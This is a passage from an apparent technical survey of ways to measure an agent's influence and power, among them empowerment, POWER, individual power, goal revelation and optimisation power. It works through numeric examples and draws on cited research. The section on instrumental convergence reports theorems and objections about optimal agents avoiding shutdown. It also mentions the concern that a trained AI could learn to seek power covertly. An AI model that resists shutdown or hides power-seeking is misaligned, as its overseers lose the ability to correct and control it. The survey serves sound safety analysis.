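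The easiest case is a linear system, in which the reading is a fixed multiple of the action plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. With several motors and sensors, a standard piece of matrix algebra called singular value decomposition splits the system into independent directions. Each has a gain σ, the factor by which it amplifies an action. If N is the variance of the noise and P limits the average squared size of the actions, the empowerment is

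E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + σ_i² P_i / N), with Σ P_i ≤ P

The remaining problem is how to divide the power P between the directions. The solution, called water-filling, treats each direction as a column in a tank, with the column's floor at height N/σ². If the tank holds an amount of water equal to P, the depth in each column is that direction's share of the power.

Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the two gains are 2 and 1, so the floors are at ¼ and 1. The first 0.75 units of power all go to the stronger direction, which has the lower floor, and give 1 bit. With 2.75 units, the water level rises to 2. The stronger direction then gets 1.75 units and contributes 1.5 bits, and the weaker one gets 1 unit and contributes 0.5 bits. The total is 2 bits.

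This answer is exact for a linear system with this kind of noise and power limit. For other systems, people replace the true dynamics with a linear approximation around the current state. The resulting estimate can be too low if the agent could start pushing a box only after a longer movement, or too high if a wall would stop the agent from moving further. The noise level also affects the result. Jung and colleagues add artificial noise to their simulations because empowerment would otherwise be at its maximum everywhere. Halving the typical size of the noise adds nearly 1 bit for every direction that already has plenty of power, so a figure in bits means little without the noise level.

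Even the ranking of two states can depend on the power limit. Suppose one state has a single usable direction with σ² = 4, another has two directions with σ² = 2 each, and the noise variance is 1. With 1 unit of power, the first state has an empowerment of 1.16 bits and the second 1 bit. With 8 units, the first has 2.52 bits and the second 3.17. Salge and colleagues found such a reversal in a simulated pendulum driven by a motor. Hanging straight down had low empowerment when the motor was weak, but became a local peak when the motor had enough power to drive the pendulum from there to everywhere it needed to go.

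### Variational lower bounds

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) estimates empowerment in systems that are too large to enumerate, including those where the agent sees only images. The method trains a neural network, the decoder, to guess which actions led from one state to another. If the agent's actions can be reliably inferred from the result, they must have affected it.

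The method starts from the identity I(A;S) = H(A) − H(A|S). The second term is the uncertainty about the actions that remains after seeing the result, and nobody can calculate it directly in a large system. If q(a|s) is the decoder's probability for action a given result s, then

I(A;S) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a|s)

*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the proof line by line. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the actions and the decoder's estimates. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the estimates match the true probabilities.

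If the four-button robot presses its buttons at random, H(A) = 2 bits. A perfect decoder identifies C and D with certainty, and when the door opens it assigns A and B a probability of ½ each. The bound then equals the true mutual information, 1.5 bits. A decoder that wrongly assigns A 90% and B 10% whenever the door opens lowers the bound to 1.13 bits, although the robot's influence hasn't changed.

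Mohamed and Rezende alternate between training the decoder on action sequences the agent has tried and adjusting the probabilities of the sequences to favour those the decoder can identify from their results. They also train another network to estimate a state's empowerment directly, which avoids repeating the whole process for every new state. They report that the resulting behaviour matches that from exact calculation where both methods are possible.

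The bound never exceeds the true empowerment, but it may fall below it if the decoder is poor or the method hasn't found the best action probabilities. The final estimates can be too high, because the additional network only approximates the bound and a decoder tested on its training data may look better than it is. Even a valid lower bound is of limited use for ruling out a large influence, since a low value may only mean that the decoder failed to detect what the actions changed.

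### What the number depends on

Empowerment is zero exactly when every available action gives the same probabilities of sensor readings. A prisoner in a sealed cell has no empowerment over the street outside if nobody there can hear him, however many different things he could shout.

Empowerment also has two upper limits. With k possible actions per step, an agent can choose among kⁿ sequences of n actions, so its open-loop empowerment over n steps is at most n log₂ k bits. Empowerment also can't exceed the largest possible entropy of the final sensor reading. If the sensor can only report "on" or "off", the limit is 1 bit, however many actions the agent has.

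Making a sensor coarser can never increase empowerment, because merging two readings can't add information about the action. If the four-button robot loses its light sensor, it can no longer distinguish button C from button D, and its empowerment falls from 1.58 bits to 1 bit. Salge and colleagues describe a similar effect with an agent that can push a box. If the agent senses only its own position, its empowerment is the same everywhere. If it also senses the box, its empowerment is higher near the box, although its actions affect the world in the same way with either sensor.

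This is a serious defect if the aim is to judge how much an AI system could change, since covering a robot's camera doesn't reduce the damage it can do. The obvious remedy is to measure the channel from the agent's actions to the state of the world instead of to its sensors. But someone then has to choose how to describe the world, and a description that is too detailed is as unhelpful as one that is too coarse. If the description includes a log of every action, each sequence of actions leaves a different record, so empowerment reaches its upper limit in every state and reflects only the number of possible sequences.

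Rounding can also mislead. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, while an observer rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.0, a step in either direction leaves the rounded position at 1, so the agent seems powerless. At 1.5, a step left gives 1 and a step right gives 2. The agent can move equally freely at both points, so the difference comes entirely from the rounding.

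The horizon also matters. With a one-step horizon, an agent in a small room with walls one step away scores the same as an agent in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in a simple maze of 100 squares can reach every square from every other, so it scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, wherever it stands. Only horizons in between distinguish good positions from bad ones. Salge and colleagues call the problem with long horizons the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can reach and sense everything no longer has a reason to prefer one place to another.

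Empowerment doesn't measure how important an agent's influence is. A button that controls a reading lamp and one that controls a dam each provide 1 bit of empowerment, and much of what an agent can influence may be useless for any goal.

### The same score for a fool and a genius

Empowerment ignores the agent's policy, so a trained pilot and a passenger who has never flown a plane would score the same if seated at the same controls. The calculation includes the sequence of movements that lands the plane, whether or not the person could find it. Salge, Glackin and Polani describe an agent's possible futures as "essentially a property of the environmental dynamics".

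The same goes for AI systems. If a company replaces a weak model with a much stronger one and leaves its tools and permissions unchanged, the system's empowerment stays the same. Removing internet access could lower the empowerment of either model. Empowerment can therefore help compare two sets of permissions, but not two models with the same permissions.

Calculating empowerment from what the agent knows would reflect only part of the agent's competence. In the door example, it lowers the score of a robot that doesn't know the wiring, but it doesn't account for how well the robot uses the information available to it. Similarly, a passenger with a flight manual has access to a great deal of information about landing the plane but may be unable to land it.

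Abel and colleagues' definition offers another option, because it takes the maximum over a chosen set of agents. If the set contains every possible policy, the result describes the position. If it contains only one agent, the result is the directed information from that agent's actual actions. For the robot that always presses D, this is zero, which seems reasonable. But a robot that skilfully turns on the light whenever somebody needs to read may also score zero, because anyone who knows its earlier observations can predict every press. A robot that presses buttons at random scores 1.5 bits. So with only one agent in the set, the score measures how unpredictable the agent's actions are rather than how skilled it is. To measure skill, we would have to give the agent different goals and check whether the results change accordingly.

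Empowerment is more useful as an upper limit. No policy can send more information through a channel than its capacity, so if the calculation is correct and covers every relevant action and outcome, a low value means that even a highly capable agent would have little influence. A high value only shows that a sufficiently capable agent would have many options.

### Plasticity

Directed information can also be measured from observations to actions. Abel and colleagues call this quantity the agent's plasticity, which is how much the agent's observations influence its actions. Since agent and environment are interchangeable in their model, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment.

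The weather station has 1 bit of plasticity for each day it reports, because the weather determines what it announces. A robot that always presses D has no plasticity, and neither does one that chooses its buttons by tossing a coin, because nothing either robot observes affects which button it presses.

This measure of plasticity doesn't require any learning, although the everyday word suggests it. A thermostat with no memory has plasticity because it responds to the temperature. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) describes an agent that maximises plasticity and has to choose between two rooms. In one, it can move around freely, while in the other, every action takes it to a random square. The agent goes to the random room because each unpredictable observation gives it something new to react to, even though there is nothing useful to learn there.

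Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity and empowerment can conflict. The reason is a conservation law, which for one agent in one environment reads

I(A;O) = I(A→O) + I(O→A)

The last term counts only observations that came before each action. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either sequence, so neither can the sum of the two flows. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and receives 100 observations, each with two possible values. The two flows can then add up to at most 100 bits. If the agent chooses its actions by tossing a coin and the environment repeats them back, all 100 bits flow from the agent to the environment. If the environment tosses the coin and the agent copies the result on its next turn, 99 bits flow from the environment to the agent, because the agent's first action comes before any observation.

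Abel and colleagues conclude that designers face a dilemma between empowerment and responsiveness, but the two conflict only near the upper limit. An agent that hardly reacts to or affects anything can increase both. The law also doesn't limit the most influence a position can offer or the most responsive an agent can be when each maximum is measured separately. In the example, the first environment offers up to 100 bits of empowerment to any agent, including the copying agent from the second case.

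Lucas and Precup report that, in a world with two states and two actions, a policy trained to maximise plasticity ends up with about 0.92 bits of plasticity per step and zero empowerment. The zero follows from their method and is not a finding about that world, though it looks like an extreme case of the trade-off. They prove that the method never needs to randomise, so the best policy picks a definite action for each history. Anyone who has seen the states so far can then work out the action, so the action adds no information about the next state. The robot that expertly turns on the light scores zero for the same reason.

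### Several agents

When several agents share a world, one agent's actions can interfere with another's. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) models this as an interference channel, like several radio transmitters on the same frequency. Each agent sends a signal to its own future state, and the other agents' actions add noise to it.

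The method starts with a linear approximation of the shared dynamics. Each agent in turn uses water-filling to divide its power, treating the others' current choices as part of the noise. This changes the noise that the others face, so they have to adjust too. The rounds continue until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose an agent has 3 units of power, a gain of 1 and a noise variance of 1. On its own, it has ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit of empowerment. If the actions of a second agent with 3 units of power reach it at full strength, the noise variance rises to 4 and the first agent's empowerment drops to 0.40 bits. If the second agent has 15 units, only 0.12 bits remain. An agent could therefore lose most of its empowerment because another agent gained power, even though its own actuators hadn't changed.

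Shah and colleagues tested the method on two simulated pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. Each pendulum acted to increase its own empowerment. If one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held back the weaker one. With similar motors, both could swing upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. When the researchers instead made one pendulum act to increase the other's empowerment, the other could swing upright even if its motor was too weak to do so alone.

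One simulation used a flock of 125 agents. Under the usual rule, in which each agent turns towards its neighbours' direction, average empowerment fell as the flock lined up, because the agents lost control over their own headings. When each agent also steered to increase its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

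In both simulations, each agent's sensor covers only its own angle or heading. If a pendulum pins down its neighbour, its empowerment therefore rises only if this gives it more control over itself. Shah and colleagues note that empowerment could also measure influence over others, but leave this for future work. Their calculation also treats the other agents' actions as noise that doesn't depend on what the first agent does, so it leaves out any influence that an agent gains by persuading, instructing or deceiving the others. That may be the most important kind of influence for an AI system that works mainly through language.

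## Does more influence mean more ability to achieve goals?

An agent with more influence is often better able to achieve its goals, but not always, because it may control many things that none of its goals depend on. Someone locked in a room with a piano can play millions of different melodies, all of which count toward their empowerment, but they still can't leave. A measure of what an agent can achieve has to include goals, and there are two main ways to do this. POWER measures how well an agent that acts perfectly could achieve its goals, averaged over many possible goals. Individual power measures how likely a particular agent, with its own habits and mistakes, would be to attain each goal on a list.

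### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, work with Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves between a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and chooses actions that determine the probabilities of the next state. A goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. The agent collects the reward of each state it visits, and every step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. Let V*(s) be the total discounted reward that the best possible policy would collect on average, starting from state s. Then

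POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

where the average runs over reward functions drawn from some chosen distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step, with earlier steps counting more. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

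Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a state it can never leave, such as being shut down, gets the same reward forever. That reward is ½ on average, so the state's POWER is ½. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in either, it picks the better one. The larger of two random numbers is ⅔ on average, so the POWER is ⅔. If the agent can stay where it is or visit one other state that it must leave immediately, the POWER is (⅔ + γ/2)/(1 + γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

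The four-button robot can choose among three outcomes. If one press permanently settles the outcome, its POWER is ¾. With k such outcomes, POWER is k/(k + 1), which approaches 1 as k grows, while empowerment, log₂ k, grows without limit. Going from 2 options to 4 raises POWER by 0.13 and going from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by 0.0005, but each adds 1 bit of empowerment.

POWER also reflects whether an agent can make several choices independently. Suppose two restaurants each serve two starters and two main courses, but at the first, the choice of starter determines the main course, while at the second, diners can choose any combination. Standard empowerment considers one moment at a time, so both restaurants offer 1 bit when the starter arrives and 1 bit when the main course arrives. POWER is higher at the second restaurant because a diner can have their favourite of each. Turner and colleagues,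 who make this point with an abstract example, acknowledge that empowerment might capture the difference if it measured the channel from actions to the whole sequence of states.

POWER can be misleading because it assumes perfect play. There is a policy under which a given person buys the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that the person has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version that replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. In their example, an agent could reach five final states, but two of them can each be reached only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With random rewards, standard POWER is ⅚ throughout, while the alternative version is ½ when the agent acts randomly, ¾ once it has learned to reach the three easy states, and ⅚ once it can reach all five.

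### What optimal policies tend to do

Bostrom and others have argued that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Turner and colleagues prove a version of this claim, showing that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

"Most" here means most of the ways to assign a given set of rewards to the possible outcomes. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with two places where it can stay, and its only goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run. Any three different rewards, such as 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Switching off is optimal only if the off state gets the 3, which happens in two of these arrangements. Entering the room is optimal in the other four.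 With 99 places to stay instead of two, switching off would be optimal in 1% of arrangements.

The general theorem compares two sets of options, where the larger contains a copy of the smaller, meaning that swapping certain pairs of states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. Making the same swaps in any reward function that favours the smaller set produces a reward function that favours the larger set. Different reward functions remain different after the swaps, so those favouring the smaller set cannot outnumber those favouring the larger one.

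The theorem requires an optimal agent that always knows the state of a finite world. The two sets of options also have to match exactly, which Turner and colleagues say is hard to satisfy when the agent discounts future rewards. The condition is easier to meet for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, because then only the states where it could end up matter. The theorem is most useful for decisions the agent can't reverse. For example, a Pac-Man player who dies is stuck at one "game over" screen, while one who survives can still reach thousands of different situations. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to die immediately, although most have nothing to do with the game's score.

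Optimal agents don't always move to states with more POWER. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can move to a state with a POWER of ¾ or to one with a POWER of ⅔. Moving to the state with less POWER is optimal with probability ⅔, and moving to the other is optimal with probability ⅓. Similarly, a large airport offers more destinations than the local railway station, but going there first may be a detour for most trips.

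### Does the theorem say anything about real agents?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorem can't support the claim that many kinds of AI agent would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He distinguishes what would help an agent from what it will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that looked for a better position from which to help people would also count as seeking POWER. The theorem mainly concerns avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also take resources from others.

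Thorstad also shows that the theorem's conclusion is easy to reverse. We can replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it only counts sheep in different ways. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could make agents safe by giving them a Dreamland. If someone replies that a sensible agent would care equally little about all those states, then we can't infer the agent's preferences from the number of states, and the argument about shutdown relied on that inference.

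His last objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards doesn't tell us how it will behave. Suppose a man assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two values would describe a robber, but it wasn't luck that kept the man from becoming one. Giving him the options of blackmail and murder wouldn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Training an AI system doesn't rearrange its rewards at random either.

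Two papers partly answer these objections. Turner and Tadepalli prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that the agent doesn't have to be optimal, as long as changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect its choices in the right way. This makes the theorem more general but doesn't establish which parameters are likely. Krakovna and Kramar come closer to answering the last objection in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider only goals that are compatible with the agent's training and argue that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their proof relies on simplifying assumptions, so its relevance to real training depends on how well those assumptions hold there.

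*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that the easy fix of punishing an AI for visibly seeking power could teach it to seek power discreetly. This is a reasonable concern about training, but it doesn't support the counting argument. Turner and colleagues note that some rearrangements are more likely than others and that designers try to choose good rewards. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward. The theorem therefore shows what would be optimal for most rearranged rewards, and predicting an agent's behaviour requires separate evidence about what the agent learned.

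Most of this doesn't count against POWER as a measure, since a state can offer many opportunities even if no agent wants them. Dreamland is the exception. If it has 100 states with independent random rewards, its POWER is about 0.99, compared with ½ for a single off state, although the agent does nothing useful in either. Giving similar states similar rewards could fix this, but somebody would then have to decide which differences between states matter, which is close to writing a list of goals.

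### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from such a list. They developed their measure for people, whose power they want AI systems to protect, but the formula also works for an artificial agent. A goal g is a set of states in which the agent would count as having succeeded. The agent's capability C(s,g) is the probability that it would attain g from state s if it pursued it, with a discount for delay:

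C(s,g) = 1 if g holds in s
C(s,g) = 0 if the interaction has ended in s without g
C(s,g) = γ · average of C(s′,g) otherwise

Here s′ is the next state. The average depends on how the agent would actually behave if it had goal g, including any mistakes. Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s,g)^ζ

If an agent can choose between k goals and attain any of them immediately and with certainty, its individual power is log₂ k bits.

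The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives more weight to reliability. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), compares a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes. With ζ = 1, both people have 1 bit of power, because log₂(2 · 1) and log₂(4 · ½) are both 1. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham suggest, the first person still has 1 bit, but the second has log₂(4 · ¼) = 0 bits. This matches the intuition that choosing which coin to toss isn't much power.

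Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of axioms. Renaming the goals must not change power, greater capability for any goal must increase it, and adding an unattainable goal must leave it unchanged. The effect of changing some capabilities must not depend on those that stay the same. Together with continuity, these axioms imply that power is an increasing function of a sum with one term for each goal. Under a further axiom, shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so each term must grow faster than in proportion to C. If discounting every capability by the same factor must never change which of two states offers more power, each term must be C raised to a fixed exponent.

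The logarithm comes from the requirement that power in two unrelated games add up. If a person has a 50% chance of attaining a goal in one game and an 80% chance in the other, they have a 40% chance of attaining both. The sum over all pairs of goals is therefore the product of the two separate sums, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The axioms for C itself, however, allow several formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

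Suppose the four-button robot has the goals "door open" and "light on", presses one button, and doesn't discount for delay. If it knows what each button does, it can be certain of achieving either goal, so its individual power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Its empowerment is 1.58 bits because empowerment also counts leaving the room unchanged. If it presses a button at random whatever its goal, it opens the door half the time and turns on the light a quarter of the time. With ζ = 2, its individual power is log₂(¼ + 1/16) = −1.68 bits. A robot that always presses D achieves neither goal, so its individual power is minus infinity.

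Heitzig and Potham rule out negative values by requiring every state to satisfy at least one goal on the list. This also gives an agent credit for a goal already met before it acts, which isn't useful for judging what the robot can do with the buttons.

The list of goals strongly affects the result. If the model records which button the robot pressed, someone could list "door open by button A" and "door open by button B" as separate goals, and the competent robot's individual power would rise from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. The formula also gives the same weight to opening a door and opening a dam.

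Individual power can be greater than empowerment even if every outcome is a goal. A two-position switch that does the opposite of what it should one time in ten gives 0.53 bits of empowerment. A person who uses it correctly attains either goal with probability 0.9, so with ζ = 1 their individual power is log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is never less than empowerment when a fully rational agent makes a single choice, every outcome is a goal and ζ = 1. The inequality can fail if the agent makes mistakes, because these reduce individual power but don't affect empowerment.

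### A chain from attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect the two measures with a third, goal revelation. This is the mutual information between the goal an agent pursues and the course of events that results, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. In their setting, a person pursues one of N goals with the help of a robot that doesn't know which. They prove that

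B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

where B is a floor calculated from individual power. Empowerment here is the closed-loop version, measured over the whole sequence of states.

To derive the floor, imagine an observer who sees what happened and guesses that the person was pursuing whichever goal was attained. This assumes that no course of events satisfies two goals at once. If the person usually succeeds, the guess is usually right, so the events must contain a lot of information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, makes this exact. If all N goals are equally likely at the start and the observer is wrong with probability at most e, then

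B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The largest possible e is 1 − 2^I/N, where I is the individual power. If e is (N − 1)/N or more, the guess may be no better than chance, and B is zero. With four goals, ζ = 1 and a 90% chance of attaining each, e is 0.1, so B is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits.

The middle step holds because the person's goal can affect the world only through their actions, so the events can't contain more information about the goal than the actions contribute to the events. The actions may contribute more, for example if the person fidgets or experiments in ways unrelated to the goal. If the goal and the observations so far determine each action, the two quantities are equal. The last step holds because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of acting, including the person's actual one.

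The four-button robot shows how much the quantities can differ. In the table, "door open" and "light on" are equally likely goals, ζ is 2, and POWER again assumes random rewards and permanent outcomes.

| How the robot acts | POWER | Empowerment | Directed information | Goal revelation | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the right button | 0.75 | 1.58 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Confuses A with C | 0.75 | 1.58 | 1 | 1 | −∞ |
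| Presses at random | 0.75 | 1.58 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.68 |
| Always presses D | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |

POWER, like empowerment, is the same in every row because it depends only on the robot's position. Goal revelation is 1 bit for both the competent robot and the confused one, since an observer who knows about the confusion can work out the goal from the wrong result. Only individual power distinguishes the robot that succeeds from the one that consistently fails.

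Ruiz-Serra and colleagues identify two reasons why events may not fully reveal a goal. Different goals may lead to the same behaviour. For example, if a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, the behaviour can reveal at most 1 bit about the goal. Different behaviours can also have the same result, as when a robot presses A for one goal and B for another, and the door opens either way.

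### High empowerment with no attainable goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then describe a person with four goals, each to enter a particular room. The person also has a board with seven switches that don't matter to any of these goals. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. A robot assistant can either make the board work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the board.

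If the board works, the person can flip one of the seven switches or none, so they have eight distinct options at each step. Over three steps, this gives 8³ = 512 possible sequences of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. But the person can't enter any room, so they attain no goal. If they keep trying to enter the room they want, nothing happens and their goal remains hidden. If the rooms are open, the person can enter any of the four at step one, two or three, or never enter one. This gives 13 possible sequences, or 3.70 bits of empowerment. The person can attain any of the four goals with certainty, and the room they enter reveals their goal completely, which is 2 bits of information.

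An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the useless board by a margin of 5.30 bits, and adding switches would increase this margin without limit. The example is artificial, but such irrelevant options are common. For example, a person who can't reach the fire exit may still be able to rearrange the books in thousands of ways.

Whether more influence means more ability to achieve goals depends on which goals are counted. If the board were a mixing desk and the person a sound engineer, the 9 bits could be what they needed. Empowerment can be calculated without choosing goals in advance, and its value doesn't depend on which goals are chosen.

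### High revelation with no attainment

Goal revelation can fail too. Suppose a person has two equally likely goals and a button for each. Each button produces the intended result 90% of the time and otherwise shows an error message that is the same for both buttons. An observer learns the goal 90% of the time and learns nothing otherwise, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits, which is above the floor of 0.53 bits calculated from attainment.

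Now somebody swaps the wires, but the person keeps pressing the same buttons. Each goal leads to the other goal's result 90% of the time. An observer who knows about the swap can identify the goal as well as before, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits. The probability of attaining the goal falls from 0.9 to 0, and the floor also falls to 0. An assistant that maximised goal revelation would rate the working and swapped buttons equally. Empowerment also stays at 0.9 bits, because the swap changes which result each button produces but not how reliably it produces it.

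Most people would notice the swap and start pressing the other button. If the model of the person includes this learning, their individual power recovers, so the measure depends heavily on how well the model predicts the person's behaviour. POWER doesn't fall at all, because it is calculated for an optimal agent, who would use the swapped buttons correctly from the start. It therefore doesn't count the mistakes that make the swap harmful.

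### How often do the measures agree?

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person could take one of eight actions, each with its own random probabilities for five outcomes. Each outcome was a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to produce the one they wanted.

The ordering held in all 50,000 states. A theorem guarantees this, so the result is mainly a check on the code. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%.

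The agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip suggests. With 50 states to choose from, two unrelated measures would agree only 2% of the time. When the measures disagreed, the difference was usually small, and the state with the highest goal revelation ranked on average at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment. However, the rankings became less similar when the researchers increased the number of actions and outcomes.

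The simulation also favoured agreement between empowerment and the ability to achieve goals. Every outcome was a goal, so no switches were useless, and no one had swapped any buttons. In a real environment with many irrelevant things to control, empowerment could be a much poorer guide to what a person can achieve.

The authors report that AI models, under their direction, did the derivations and wrote the code and the first draft. The main proof is a short combination of standard inequalities, and readers can check the two counterexamples by counting outcomes.

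### What each measure requires

Empowerment requires neither a list of goals nor a model of the agent, which is an advantage if nobody knows what the agent wants.

POWER requires a distribution over reward functions and assumes the agent acts optimally. It can estimate what the most capable possible agent could gain from a position, but it overestimates what a less capable agent could do there. The version based on the best policy the agent knows avoids that overestimate, but requires finding out what the agent knows.

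Calculating individual power requires a list of goals and a model of how the agent would pursue each one. The list doesn't have to identify the agent's actual goal, but an omitted goal has no effect on the result, however dangerous or valuable it is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that if the model of a person is wrong, their floor applies to the modelled person and not necessarily to the real one. They also derive a different floor that evaluators could estimate from records of real interactions, even if the goals overlap.

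## How much of an outcome did the system itself bring about?

A system brought about an outcome to the extent that the outcome would have been unlikely without it. Knowing the system's options isn't enough to determine this. One way to measure the contribution is to rank the outcomes by preference and calculate how improbable a result at least as good would have been without the system. Another is to ignore preferences and trace how changes in one part of the world lead to changes in another.

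### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best. He counts those at least as good as the actual one, divides by the total number of outcomes and converts the fraction to bits. The second-best of eight outcomes gives a fraction of ¼, or 2 bits. MacDermott's review *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with probabilities:

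OP(x) = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least as good as x)

Suppose a caretaker opens the four-button robot's door on one day in 16, chosen at random, and the robot presses button A, which also opens it, every day. If an open door is better than a closed one, the default probability of an outcome this good is 1/16, so the robot exerts 4 bits of optimisation power. If the door were open on only nine days in ten, the robot would average 3.6 bits, because a closed door scores zero.

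Yudkowsky interprets the score as how surprising the outcome would be without an optimiser, so a high score is evidence that there is one. A commenter on his post correctly objects that the strength of this evidence also depends on how probable the result is with an optimiser present. If any optimiser would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would occur by default only once in 1,024 times. In the door example, the door is certain to be open if the robot is present and has a 1/16 chance of being open otherwise, so an open door favours the robot's presence by 16 to 1.

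A system can also score bits by luck. If it does nothing and outcomes are finely graded, the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average score is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. A single good result is therefore weak evidence of influence, and an average over many trials should be compared with the default average.

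The terminology varies too. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a guide from a group that studies the theory of agents, uses "optimization power" to mean optimisation per unit of time.

### Four bits or none?

The robot always presses A, so the mutual information between its action and the door is zero. Its empowerment is still positive because it could have pressed something else.

The two measures give different values because they make different comparisons. Mutual information compares the results of the different actions the robot actually takes, and this robot takes only one. Optimisation power compares the result with what would have happened by default.

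The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a signal lamp is on half the time by default, and an operator tosses a coin each minute to decide whether to switch it on or off. The operator's choice and the lamp's state share 1 bit of mutual information, but the lamp is still on half the time, so someone who prefers it on is no better off. Average optimisation power is half a bit with or without the operator.

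Mutual information is better for testing whether an outcome changes with a system's decisions, as when someone checks that a control panel is connected. Optimisation power is better for testing whether the system moved the world towards a particular goal, but using it requires specifying that goal and a default.

### What would have happened otherwise?

The default is the harder of the two to choose. In MacDermott's review, it can be what we would expect if the system didn't act, if it took some default action, or before it acted. The choice can change the robot's score a lot. If the alternative is a robot that always presses D, the open door scores 4 bits. If the alternative is a robot that presses buttons at random, the door would have been open with probability 17/32, and the score is only 0.91 bits. If the owners would have bought another robot of the same kind, the score is zero.

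A random default also limits the score. Someone pressing buttons at random presses A a quarter of the time, so anything that A reliably causes has a default probability of at least ¼ and can't score more than 2 bits. There is no such limit if the default is to do nothing.

One commenter on the review argues that finding the right default is the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible measure should give more credit for getting one in the desert. But to calculate that credit, we have to know how unlikely the taco was, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

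Another reader objects that someone who knows exactly how an optimiser works is never surprised by its results, so its score would fall to zero. The reply is to calculate the surprise as if no optimiser were present, whatever we actually know. This answers the objection but leaves open what we should imagine in the optimiser's place.

Optimisation power doesn't measure effort either. If one button produces the best possible world and the button next to it produces a taco, pressing the first scores far higher, although both are equally easy to press. Yudkowsky points out that Deep Blue's programmers only had to build it once, whereas the program has to search for good moves in every game. If the default is a world without Deep Blue, the score for a won game combines the contributions of the program and its programmers.

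### Preferences without magnitudes

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. If three outcomes are equally likely, the middle one scores 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. A utility function captures these differences by assigning a number to each outcome. But its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, so a good measure shouldn't depend on them.

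MacDermott's review considers a repair that measures every utility from the worst possible outcome:

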